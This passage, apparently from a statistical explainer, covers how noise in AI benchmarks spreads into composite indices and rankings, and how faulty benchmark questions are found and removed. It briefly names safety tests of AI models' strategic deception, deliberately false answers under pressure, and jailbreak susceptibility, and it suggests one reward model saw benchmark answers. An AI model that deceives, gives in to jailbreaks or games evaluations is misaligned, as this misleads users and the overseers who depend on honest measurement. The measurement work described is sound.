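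When only a few models are tested, a question can perfectly separate the stronger models from the weaker ones by chance. Suppose five models each have a 50% chance of passing a question, regardless of their ability. In four of the 32 possible patterns of results, the stronger models all pass and the weaker ones all fail. One such question in eight would therefore appear to discriminate perfectly, or about 25 in a benchmark of 200 such questions. With 20 models, only about one in 55,000 would.

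Real data show a similar problem, even with well over a hundred models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

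METR estimates task difficulty from human completion times rather than AI results, so it can fit each AI model separately. An index that estimates difficulty from AI results is less reliable at the frontier, where only one or two models may have solved the hardest questions. Including many older models does little to improve the difficulty estimates for those questions, because the older models all fail them.

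### When to retire a saturated component

A benchmark stops being able to show improvement before any model reaches 100%. Suppose the best model so far has solved 35 of 40 tasks, and a newer model solves all 40. If the two models were equally good, all five tasks on which they differ would favour the same model about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. So with one run per task, no later model can score significantly higher than the first. The same is true of a benchmark of any size once the best model has five or fewer tasks left to solve.

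Cybench is well past that point, since Claude Mythos solved all 40 tasks. In testimony to Congress, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that many public hacking benchmarks were close to saturation and that their results no longer meaningfully tracked improvement. This is enough reason to retire Cybench when ranking the leading models. If they all score 100%, keeping it as one of six equally weighted components leaves the ranking unchanged and shrinks every gap between their overall scores by a sixth. If some miss one task and score 97.5%, the differences may be only noise.

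Retiring Cybench would discard useful information about weaker models. GPT-4o mini solved three of the 40 tasks, and the benchmark measures best when a model solves half of them. This is a reason to keep Cybench for small and open-weight models in an index that covers them as well as the leading ones. Even on a saturated benchmark, a perfect score is strong evidence that a model can solve puzzles of this kind, and an index with a fixed capability threshold may need that evidence.

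An index based on item response theory automatically gives a saturated component little weight, because its questions provide little information about strong models. But one failure on an easy question can still lower a strong model's estimate, as the short tasks lowered the slope in METR's fit. One of METR's alternative curves reduces this effect by capping the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, which allows for occasional mistakes.

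Saturation can also begin well below 100%. If tests in a programming benchmark reject correct code, the best models may level off at 80 or 90% even if they keep improving. A tester should check the remaining failures before deciding whether a benchmark can still measure improvement.

A component that every model fails separates models as poorly as a saturated one, but the case for retiring it is weaker. In one of METR's new tasks, AI models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. That result can't rank the models, but it suggests an upper limit on their ability to do this work. The task will also become more informative when some models start to succeed, whereas a saturated benchmark will only become less informative about the frontier.

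Replacing a saturated component is likely to get harder. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark's value as the sum of its questions' contributions. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models, and less if it has leaked into their training data. They assume that the cost of writing questions rises faster and faster with difficulty, which implies that keeping a benchmark useful becomes steadily more expensive. The conclusion depends on that assumption, but METR's and AISI's longest tasks lack human timings, which suggests that the problem is real.

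Retiring a benchmark also breaks the record of progress unless the old and new benchmarks share a scale. Item response theory can place models on one scale even when they answered different questions, as long as enough models took both benchmarks or enough questions appear in both. Models with middling scores on both benchmarks make the best links. Mythos would be a poor link between Cybench and a harder successor, because its perfect score on Cybench only sets a lower limit on its ability.

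## How does uncertainty in single benchmarks pass into an index?

How much of a benchmark's error reaches an index depends mainly on the benchmark's weight and on whether other components share the error. The best-known indices combine scores in very different ways, so the same noisy benchmark could dominate one index and barely affect another.

### How four indices combine scores

The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, launched in late 2025, has the simplest formula, a plain average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

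| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | How useful the model is for biology questions that could also help someone cause harm |
| Agent Red Teaming | How well the model withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam – Miscalibration | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure leads the model to give deliberately false answers |
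| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

Each test has a weight of one sixth, so a point on overconfidence counts as much as a point on help with virology. The Center runs all the tests itself, which should make missing scores rare. In the Center's launch announcement, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest, with a score of 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth. The announcement gives no margins of error and no rule for missing scores.

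Concordia AI publishes a Risk Index for each of four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control over AI. Each index combines a Capability Score, based on tests such as Cybench, with a Safety Score, based on measures such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. The summary of the first results doesn't include the formula, the weights, the treatment of missing scores or any uncertainty intervals, so readers can't calculate the index's error from it.

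The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no fixed weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, which applies the curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

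Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. If a benchmark has a known share of wrong answer keys, it also rescales the highest achievable score to 100%. Rescaling also enlarges the standard errors. The first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had errors in 40% of its problems, so Epoch AI has to divide scores on it by 0.6, which makes the standard error two thirds larger.

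The ECI needs no special rule for missing scores, because the fit uses whichever scores exist. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model. Using only the available scores works well if the gaps are unrelated to how the model would have performed. But 14 of the 59 benchmarks rely on scores reported by developers, who may leave out their worst results. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and reduces it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

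The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis tests models independently and retries a failed request up to 30 times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures.

Eight of the nine evaluations produce percentages. The ninth, AA-Briefcase, tests long office projects and produces an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so 100 Elo points equal 5 points on that component. It also freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, which keeps published scores stable but also leaves an unlucky first measurement in place.

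### The error of a weighted average

If a component has a weight of one sixth and its score is six points too high, the index will be one point too high. The error in a weighted average is the sum of all such contributions. Squaring that sum and averaging over repeated measurements gives the variance:

variance of index = Σ wᵢ² × SEᵢ² + 2 × Σ wᵢ × wⱼ × Cov(i, j)

Here wᵢ is the weight of component i and SEᵢ is its standard error. The second sum covers every pair of components i and j, and Cov(i, j) is the covariance of their errors, which is positive if the two scores tend to be too high or too low together. If the errors are independent, the second sum is zero.

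Suppose an index has six equally weighted components, five with a standard error of 1 point and one with a standard error of 8. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is about 8 points on a 40-question test and 1 point on a 2,500-question test. If the errors are independent, the variance of the index is (5 × 1² + 8²)/36, or 1.92, and its standard error is 1.38 points. The noisy component accounts for 64/69 of the variance, or 93%.

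If the sixth component were as precise as the others, the standard error of the index would fall from 1.38 to 0.41. Measuring the other five perfectly would only reduce it to 1.33. Quadrupling the number of questions in the sixth component would halve that component's standard error and reduce the index's to 0.76. Dropping the component would also reduce the index's standard error, but it would change what the index measures.

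The same formula roughly estimates the precision of the Artificial Analysis index. The estimates below assume that a model scores 50% on every component and that its answers vary as in Miller's example. For AA-Briefcase, they assume one comparison per task with an equally strong opponent.

| Evaluation | Weight | Questions | Runs | Estimated standard error (points) | Share of index variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
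| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 3 | 4.5 | 33% |
| CritPt (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | 5.4 | 22% |
| FrontierCode | 15% | 132 | 3 | 3.2 | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | 4.6 | 16% |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | 1 | 1.8 | 6% |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | 3.4 | 2% |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 2% |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | about 1 | 1% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | 2.0 | 1% |

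On these assumptions, the index has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which would give a 95% interval of about ±2.3 points. The coding and science components carry half the weight but account for 89% of the variance, because each has only 40 to 132 tasks. AA-Omniscience has more questions than the other eight evaluations combined and contributes almost no error. The standard error is only about 0.7 points if the index is treated as an estimate of performance on these exact questions.

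In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 65 at its second-highest effort setting and Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 at its highest. If the index was about as precise then, the two-point gap was 1.2 standard errors if the two models' errors were independent, or 1.7 if they had a correlation of 0.5. The gap is not significant at the 5% level in either case. Artificial Analysis described the two models as effectively tied on AA-Briefcase, where their Elo ratings were 1,694 and 1,685. Under the current conversion, that nine-point difference changes the index by 0.07 points.

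### Errors that components share

As with questions, averaging over more components does little for errors that they share. If k components have equal weights, the same standard error and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the formula becomes:

variance of index = SE² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

If an index averages six components, each with a standard error of 2 and uncorrelated errors, its standard error is 0.82. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the index's standard error rises to 1.53, about the same as averaging 1.7 independent components. Adding more components with the same standard error and correlation cannot reduce it below 1.41.

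A shared grader can cause this kind of correlation. AI models grade at least four of the evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index (AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond), which together have 45% of the weight. Suppose the graders all tend to favour the same writing style, and this shifts a model's four scores by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The shift adds (0.45 × 2)², or 0.81, to the variance of the index and raises its standard error from about 1.2 to 1.5.

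On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by using judges from three developers. The same judge grades a given rubric check for every model, so leniency towards all models alike cancels out in comparisons, but leniency towards one model's style still biases them. Likewise, a shared scaffold that happens to suit one model raises that model's scores on every agent test.

The covariance in the formula is between the components' errors. Scores are also usually correlated across models, because strong models tend to do well on every component. That correlation mostly reflects real ability, so using it in the formula would exaggerate the error. A tester can estimate the error covariance by rerunning several components on the same model with different graders or scaffolds and checking whether the scores move together.

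### When the data set the weights

For the ECI, the effect of a benchmark's noise depends on its slope. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* converts noise in a score into uncertainty in the ECI by dividing it by the slope of the curve at that score. Epoch AI gives the slopes of two benchmarks with the same difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI have a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI also assumes that noise shrinks as scores approach 0 or 100%. If both benchmarks have a noise level of 5 percentage points in the middle of the range, each one alone would place a model on the ECI scale with the following standard error:

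| Expected score | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 12.6 | 4.8 |

The fit gives more weight to the more informative benchmark. For a model that scores 50% on both, ARC-AGI gets about 87% of the weight and the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.9. A plain average of the two estimates would have a standard error of 1.3, which is worse than using ARC-AGI alone. A noisy benchmark can't dominate the ECI the way one component dominated the six-component example.

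This weighting relies on the assumption that all the benchmarks measure one common capability, and Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's formula treats these deviations as independent noise. But if a model specialises in programming, its scores on all the programming benchmarks will probably be higher than predicted, so the model's interval will be too narrow.

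Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates intervals. Ho and colleagues moved one model's estimated capability until the overall fit became 5% worse, and drew the error bar to that point. These bars show how sensitive the fit is to the estimate, but they have no stated probability of containing the true capability. The current version estimates each benchmark's noise from the data and reports 90% credible intervals, which contain the true capability with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

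Even these intervals describe only a model's position relative to two reference models. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither score has any uncertainty. A 2026 Epoch AI table, apparently made with an earlier method, also puts GPT-5 at 150 but gives it an interval from 147.3 to 156.3. The intervals differ because the two methods treat the reference points differently, not because anyone has measured GPT-5 perfectly.

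Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes narrower indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index draws on 34 benchmarks that are not in the general fit. Epoch AI calculates intervals for these indices with a bootstrap that redraws each model's benchmark results. A model can qualify with only two results, in which case half of the redraws contain the same result twice. If the two results agree about the model's capability, redrawing them adds no width to the interval, much as bootstrapping a perfect score on a single benchmark gives an interval of zero width. The interval's width then comes only from uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes.

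### Multiplying capability by lack of safeguards

A risk index may also multiply components, because a model poses little risk of misuse if it either can't do harm or reliably refuses to. Let C be the model's score on dangerous tasks and U the share of harmful requests that it agrees to help with:

risk = C × U

A small error in C changes the result by U times that error, and a small error in U changes it by C times that error. If the errors are independent:

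standard error of risk ≈ √(U² × SE_C² + C² × SE_U²)

The table compares two models that each solve 60% of 40 dangerous tasks. One helps with 10 out of 100 harmful requests and the other with 90.

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (standard error) | 60% (7.7) | 60% (7.7) |
| Harmful requests it helps with (standard error) | 10% (3.0) | 90% (3.0) |
| Risk (standard error) | 6.0 (2.0) | 54.0 (7.2) |
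| Share of variance from the capability test | 16% | 94% |

The capability test is equally noisy for both models, but it accounts for most of the error only in the score of the model with weaker safeguards. Testers would improve that estimate far more by adding dangerous tasks than by sending more harmful requests. For the model with strong safeguards, they should send more harmful requests. That model has the smaller absolute error, but its error is 33% of its score, compared with 13% for the other model.

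The formula fails if a model refuses all 100 requests, because both the risk and its standard error come out as zero. The Wilson interval for the share of requests the model would help with extends to 3.7%, so a model with a capability of 60% could still have a risk of about 2.2.

If the two tests share an error, the variance gains another term, 2 × C × U × Cov(C, U). For example, if a faulty tool stops a model from finishing its work in both tests, the model will look both less capable and less willing to help with harmful requests, and multiplying the two scores compounds the error.

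### What noise does to rankings

Suppose one model's true index score is one point higher than another's. If the errors in their measured scores are independent and each score has a standard error of 0.41, the index will rank the two models in the wrong order about 4% of the time. With a standard error of 1.38, as in the six-component example, it will do so about 30% of the time.

As in the MMLU ranking, comparing many pairs of models produces false positives. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but the pairs share models, so their results tend to agree. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the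 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced the rate to 4%. A single test of whether any of the models differed had a false positive rate of 5%.

Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after it. No two neighbours in the ranking differed significantly, even before correction.

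Tiers of such models rarely have clear boundaries, because a test may separate the first model from the third but neither of them from the second. An interval for each model's rank avoids this problem. The best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

Yi-6B, for example, came fifth out of six. After the correction, only the top model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, scored significantly higher than Yi-6B, and Yi-6B didn't score significantly higher than any other model. Its rank could therefore be anything from second to sixth. With a mixed-effects model instead of paired tests, the p-value for its gap to Mistral was 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033, so the interval for its rank would run from first to sixth.

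Small changes in score can change which model ranks first on the ECI. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. But in Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.29 to 161.00. Epoch AI fits all models together, so new data can shift a model's score even without new tests of that model.

In the table, the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, and the interval for Fable 5 runs from 158.2 to 169.2. Each is about 40 times as wide as the gap between the two scores. But the overlap doesn't show how the models compare, since much of the uncertainty may come from estimates of benchmark difficulty, which affect both scores alike. Epoch AI's current fit produces thousands of plausible sets of capability estimates, each covering all the models. Ranking the models within each set would give an interval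 for each model's rank that accounts for these shared errors.

Small gaps also matter less when progress is fast. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the original scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. The top ten therefore spanned about four months of progress.

### Why record scores are too high

The top model in a ranking is usually there partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky. For two equally good models, the higher score equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected gap is 2/√π, or 1.13 standard errors, so the higher score is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. The bias grows with the number of models:

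| Equally good models | Expected excess of the top score (standard errors) | Excess if the standard error is 1.38 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 |

Real models differ in ability, which makes the bias smaller. A model far ahead of the others in ability would come first even without luck, so its score has almost no bias from this source. The bias is largest when several models are nearly tied.

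On an index where lower scores are safer, the bias makes the leading model look safer than it is. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 33.6 was the lowest of at least nine models, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. The size of the bias depends on the error of the index and on how close the other models' scores were.

Noise also tends to raise the highest Risk Index seen so far as more models are tested, even if none of them is more dangerous than the last. This record can never fall, and Concordia AI reports that it rose over one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. If every model had a true value of 40 and the index had a standard error of 4, going from 10 models to 40 would raise the expected record from 46.2 to 48.6, or about 5%. Noise of that size would explain only a small part of the increases Concordia AI found, but its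 actual size is unknown.

The same bias can enter an index through its components. For each benchmark in the ECI, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across settings such as the amount of reasoning. Using the best setting makes sense because the aim is to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But a model tested at five settings has more chances to get a lucky score than a model tested at one. If all five settings were equally good, the best of five single runs on GPQA Diamond would be about 3.4 points too high, given the answer noise in Miller's example.

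Repeated runs reduce this bias. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which would cut the excess in this example to about 0.8 points. When a record matters, a tester can run the leading model again and report only the new result. This removes the bias from lucky answers, but a model that happened to suit the original questions will keep that advantage until the tester uses new questions.

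## When should a single question be removed from a benchmark?

Maintainers should remove a question when a reviewer can identify a specific fault in it that can't be fixed. A strange pattern of results is a good reason to reread the question, but it isn't enough to justify deleting it, because sound questions also produce strange patterns, especially when few models have taken the test.

### Grounds for removal

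Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, searched nine benchmarks for faulty questions, and most of the examples below come from their audit. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and AIR-Bench tests how models respond to harmful requests.

| Ground | Example | Can it be repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | A GSM8K problem about fundraising has the key 2,280, but the amounts add up to 2,180 | Yes, by correcting the key |
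| Ambiguous or incomplete question | An econometrics question in MMLU refers to "question 21", which the model never sees | Sometimes, by restoring the missing text |
| Broken grader or test environment | A GSM8K grader accepts "$7" and rejects "$7.00" | Usually |
| Leaked answer | A model's training data included the question and its answer | No, it needs a replacement |
| Tests something else | An AIR-Bench prompt uses "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better | Sometimes, by rewording |

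Difficulty is not a reason to remove a question. Neither is an unexpected result, such as a weak model beating a strong one, because the strong model may have a real weakness.

Repairing a faulty question is usually better than removing it, because repair keeps the sample large. Many faults are in the grader and can be fixed without changing the question. Truong and colleagues found about 30 faulty questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, and 93% of the faults were grading errors. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) compared two AI judges on a cleaned-up set of olympiad mathematics problems. In a human audit of the cases where the judges disagreed, the older judge was wrong 96.4% of the time.

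### Correlation with the rest of the test

The simplest statistical screen compares results on one question with scores on all the others. Suppose six models score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on the rest of a benchmark. If only the third, fifth and sixth pass the question, the correlation between passing it and the score on the rest is 0.68. Now suppose the answer key is wrong, so the strong models choose the right option and are marked wrong, and only the first and third happen to choose the option in the key. The correlation is then −0.62.

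The tester leaves the question out of the total because otherwise it would be partly correlated with itself.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applied this screen to 567 MMLU questions with 66 models, and to 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with 72 newer models. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, meaning that models that did better on the other questions tended to pass it more often. Other MMLU questions had correlations near or below zero. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of weakly correlated questions, but some remained even though experts had reviewed the benchmark. A low correlation can mean that the answer key is wrong or that the question tests a skill few other questions cover.

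The screen also can't detect a fault that most of the questions share. Task 15 of bAbI, an older reasoning test, asks which animal a character is afraid of. When the paper grouped the questions by how models performed on them, the groups matched the answers almost exactly, and all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group. The scores therefore partly reflect which animals a model tends to name, and removing individual questions wouldn't fix that.

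### Associations between pairs of questions

A second family of screens compares questions in pairs. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If that total contains all the information in the answers about a model's ability, a single ability must underlie performance on every question. Models that pass one question will be stronger on average than models that fail it, so they should pass any other question at least as often. The true covariance between two questions therefore can't be negative.

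One version of the screen adds up a question's covariances with all the others and divides by the amount of variation that chance would produce. For m models:

Z = √(m − 1) × (sum of covariances with other questions) / √(sum of products of the two variances in each pair)

A question with a Z below zero goes to a reviewer.

Another version uses the tetrachoric correlation. Two right-or-wrong questions of unequal difficulty can't have an ordinary correlation of 1, even if they test exactly the same skill. The tetrachoric correlation instead assumes that a model answers a question correctly when a hidden, normally distributed quantity reaches a threshold, and it estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities for the two questions. The estimate becomes unstable when one of the four combinations of results never occurs, for example when no model passes the harder question and fails the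 easier one.

Both versions assume that the benchmark measures a single ability. If it mixes several skills, two sound questions can have negative covariance.

### Fit to a response model

The third kind of screen uses item response theory to predict how often models at each ability level should pass a question, and looks for questions where the predictions fail. The traditional measure is the squared gap between each result and its predicted probability, divided by the variance expected from chance and averaged over the models. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher value means the results are more erratic than predicted.

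Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, designed a version that looks specifically for wrong keys. Their curve has a lower limit c and an upper limit d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

They fit the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1, so that stronger models match the key more often, and once with d fixed at 0, so that stronger models match it less often. If the second curve fits the results better, the key may be wrong. A question that is merely hard should fit the first curve, because the few models that pass it are usually strong.

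Land and Bikel tested 114 models on seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong answer keys. Of all 874 questions that fitted the second curve better, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other questions.

Those rates probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-5.4, rather than a human expert, decided which keys were wrong, based on the judgements of several strong models. The screen also flags questions where strong models disagree with the key, so its flags and GPT-5.4's decisions are bound to agree to some extent. A much simpler rule, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, had a precision of 91.5% on its top 200.

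### The signed isotonic coefficient

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, proposed a screen that doesn't assume a particular curve. It has four steps:

1. For each pair of questions, find the non-decreasing function of the score on the first that best predicts the score on the second.
2. Calculate R², the share of the variance in the second question that this function explains.
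3. Give R² a minus sign if the two questions tend to move in opposite directions.
4. Average a question's values over all its pairs, and review the questions with the lowest averages first.

Suppose 40 models answer two questions. Of the 20 that pass the first, 16 pass the second. Of the 20 that fail the first, 8 pass the second. The best prediction of a model's chance of passing the second question is therefore 80% if it passed the first and 40% if it failed. The variance of scores on the second question is 0.24, and 0.20 remains after the prediction, so R² is 0.04/0.24, or 0.17.

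This equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two questions, which is 0.41. For right-or-wrong questions with a positive association, the two calculations always agree. With a negative association, the best non-decreasing function is flat, so R² is zero and the minus sign has no effect. The method is therefore more useful on benchmarks with partial credit.

Hardy and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen faulty question ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

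| Screen | High-school mathematics (MMLU) | GSM8K | Five other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary correlation between pairs | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Tetrachoric correlation between pairs | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Correlation with the rest of the test | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Discrimination from item response theory | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

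The new coefficient did clearly better than most of the others on high-school mathematics and about as well as them elsewhere. It also had the best average rank in a stress test that repeatedly drew 50 models and 200 questions. Hardy and colleagues took their lists of faulty questions from Truong and colleagues and an earlier study, and did no new expert review. They present the coefficient as a way to decide which questions to review first, since it can't identify what is wrong with a question.

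### How many flagged questions were faulty?

Truong and colleagues used results from 40 to 91 models per benchmark to rank the questions by average tetrachoric correlation, then had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, and a native speaker checked a Thai exam. For some general subjects, the reviewers relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

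On the best of the nine benchmarks, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) were faulty. This is the paper's headline figure of "up to 84%", and precision on the other benchmarks was often lower. The screen was still useful. On GSM8K, it led the reviewer to 16 faulty questions that an earlier audit had missed.

No single screen found every known fault in GSM8K, and different screens flagged different questions. A question that passes one screen may therefore still be faulty.

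### False alarms

Suppose a sound question has a true correlation of 0.3 with the rest of the test. With 20 models, the measured correlation will be negative about 10% of the time by chance. A program that deletes every question with a negative correlation will therefore delete about 100 out of 1,000 such questions.

The last column below applies if the benchmark also contains 50 faulty questions with a true correlation of −0.3. The calculation treats the models as independent.

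| Models | Sound questions flagged, out of 1,000 | Share of flagged questions that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 206 | 16% |
| 20 | 101 | 31% |
| 40 | 30 | 62% |
| 60 | 10 | 84% |
| 80 | 3 | 94% |

Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Models with similar training data make similar mistakes, so 80 closely related models may provide no more evidence than 20 independent ones.

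*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang et al., 2026) shows that the choice of models can greatly affect how many questions are flagged as possibly faulty. Hu and colleagues ranked six models from weakest to strongest, asked each one every question 20 times, and flagged questions where stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would easily explain. This method flagged 3.8% of GSM8K questions with six Qwen2.5 models and 28.1% with six models from different families. On GPQA, it flagged about half of the questions with every set of models. Hu and colleagues treat the flags as prompts for review, not as confirmation of a fault.

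### Questions that only one model solves

A hard question can look faulty when a new model is the first to solve it. If only one of m models passes, the question's correlation with the rest of the test is z/√(m − 1), where z is the number of standard deviations by which that model's score on the rest exceeds the average. For a model one standard deviation above average, the correlation is 0.23 with 20 models and 0.11 with 80. If the model is a specialist that scores below average on the rest, the correlation is negative.

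Questions that only one model has solved are common on hard benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. It was the only model in the comparison with web search, which probably helped on problems that require obscure knowledge. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, in both of its runs, solved one problem that no other model had solved.

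The person who wrote a problem can settle whether a model's success on it is real. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how mathematicians reviewed GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to their own problems. The number theorist Dan Romik was impressed by the solution to a problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone judged two solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Such shortcuts could justify rewriting a problem, because they can let a model pass without the skill the problem was meant to test.

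When only one model matches the answer key on a question, that can also be a sign that the answers leaked, especially if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they detected, while comparable models agreed with 38%. Good reasoning rarely leads to the same wrong answer as the key, so the model may have seen the benchmark's answers or been tuned too closely to the benchmark.

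### How deletion biases later comparisons

Even if every deleted question is faulty, the choice of which questions to check can favour one model. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both get the same 700 right, each gets another 100 right that the other gets wrong, and both get the last 100 wrong. A tenth of the questions in each of these four groups are faulty.

If A's developer checks only the 200 questions that A failed, it will find 20 faulty ones, 10 of which B passed. Removing them raises A's score to 800/980, or 81.6%, and B's to 790/980, or 80.6%. A now leads by a point, although the models are equally good. If the developer had checked all 1,000 questions, it would have removed 100, and both models would have stayed at 80%.

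Deleting questions with low correlations causes a different bias by narrowing what the benchmark measures. Suppose a benchmark has 90 chemistry and 10 biology questions, and skill in one subject is unrelated to skill in the other. If any two questions in the same subject have a correlation of 0.2, a chemistry question will have a correlation of 0.43 with the rest of the test, and a biology question only 0.04. With 60 models, about 37% of the biology questions will appear to have a negative correlation, compared with almost none of the chemistry questions. A rule that automatically deleted such questions would gradually turn the benchmark into a chemistry test, and later models that are good at biology would get less credit for it. Screening each subject separately avoids this, and Hardy and colleagues recommend it for benchmarks that cover several skills.

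The benchmark will also look more reliable after the deletions, partly because the tester removed the questions that happened to be inconsistent with the rest in this set of results. A fair check needs models whose results were not used to choose the deletions.

### Safeguards

Maintainers can avoid most of these problems by writing down the grounds for removal before they look at any scores. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) similarly registered in advance a limit of 1.30 for the misfit measure in its response-model screen. It reported which questions misfitted but deleted none.

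Reviewers should see the question, the answer key and a selection of answers without the models' names, and they shouldn't know which model would gain from removing the question. It also helps to include some randomly chosen questions that the screen didn't flag. Reviewers then can't assume that every question they see is faulty, and the faults they find in the unflagged questions can be used to estimate how many the screen missed.

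Maintainers can label a question that reviewers exclude and keep it in the full dataset. In the olympiad mathematics benchmark mentioned above, the maintainers edited 647 problems and labelled another 247 as unsuitable for exact-answer grading. They published a filtered set of 4,181 problems without the labelled ones, so anyone can see what the filter excludes.

Every revision needs a version number, and the maintainers need to re-score all the models they intend to compare. They can recalculate scores from saved answers if they remove a question or correct the answer key, but they have to run the models again if they change a question's wording.

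Re-scoring matters most on saturated benchmarks, where faulty questions can account for many of the remaining failures. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place on GSM8K after a revision, although only about 5% of the questions were invalid.

### FrontierMath before and after revision

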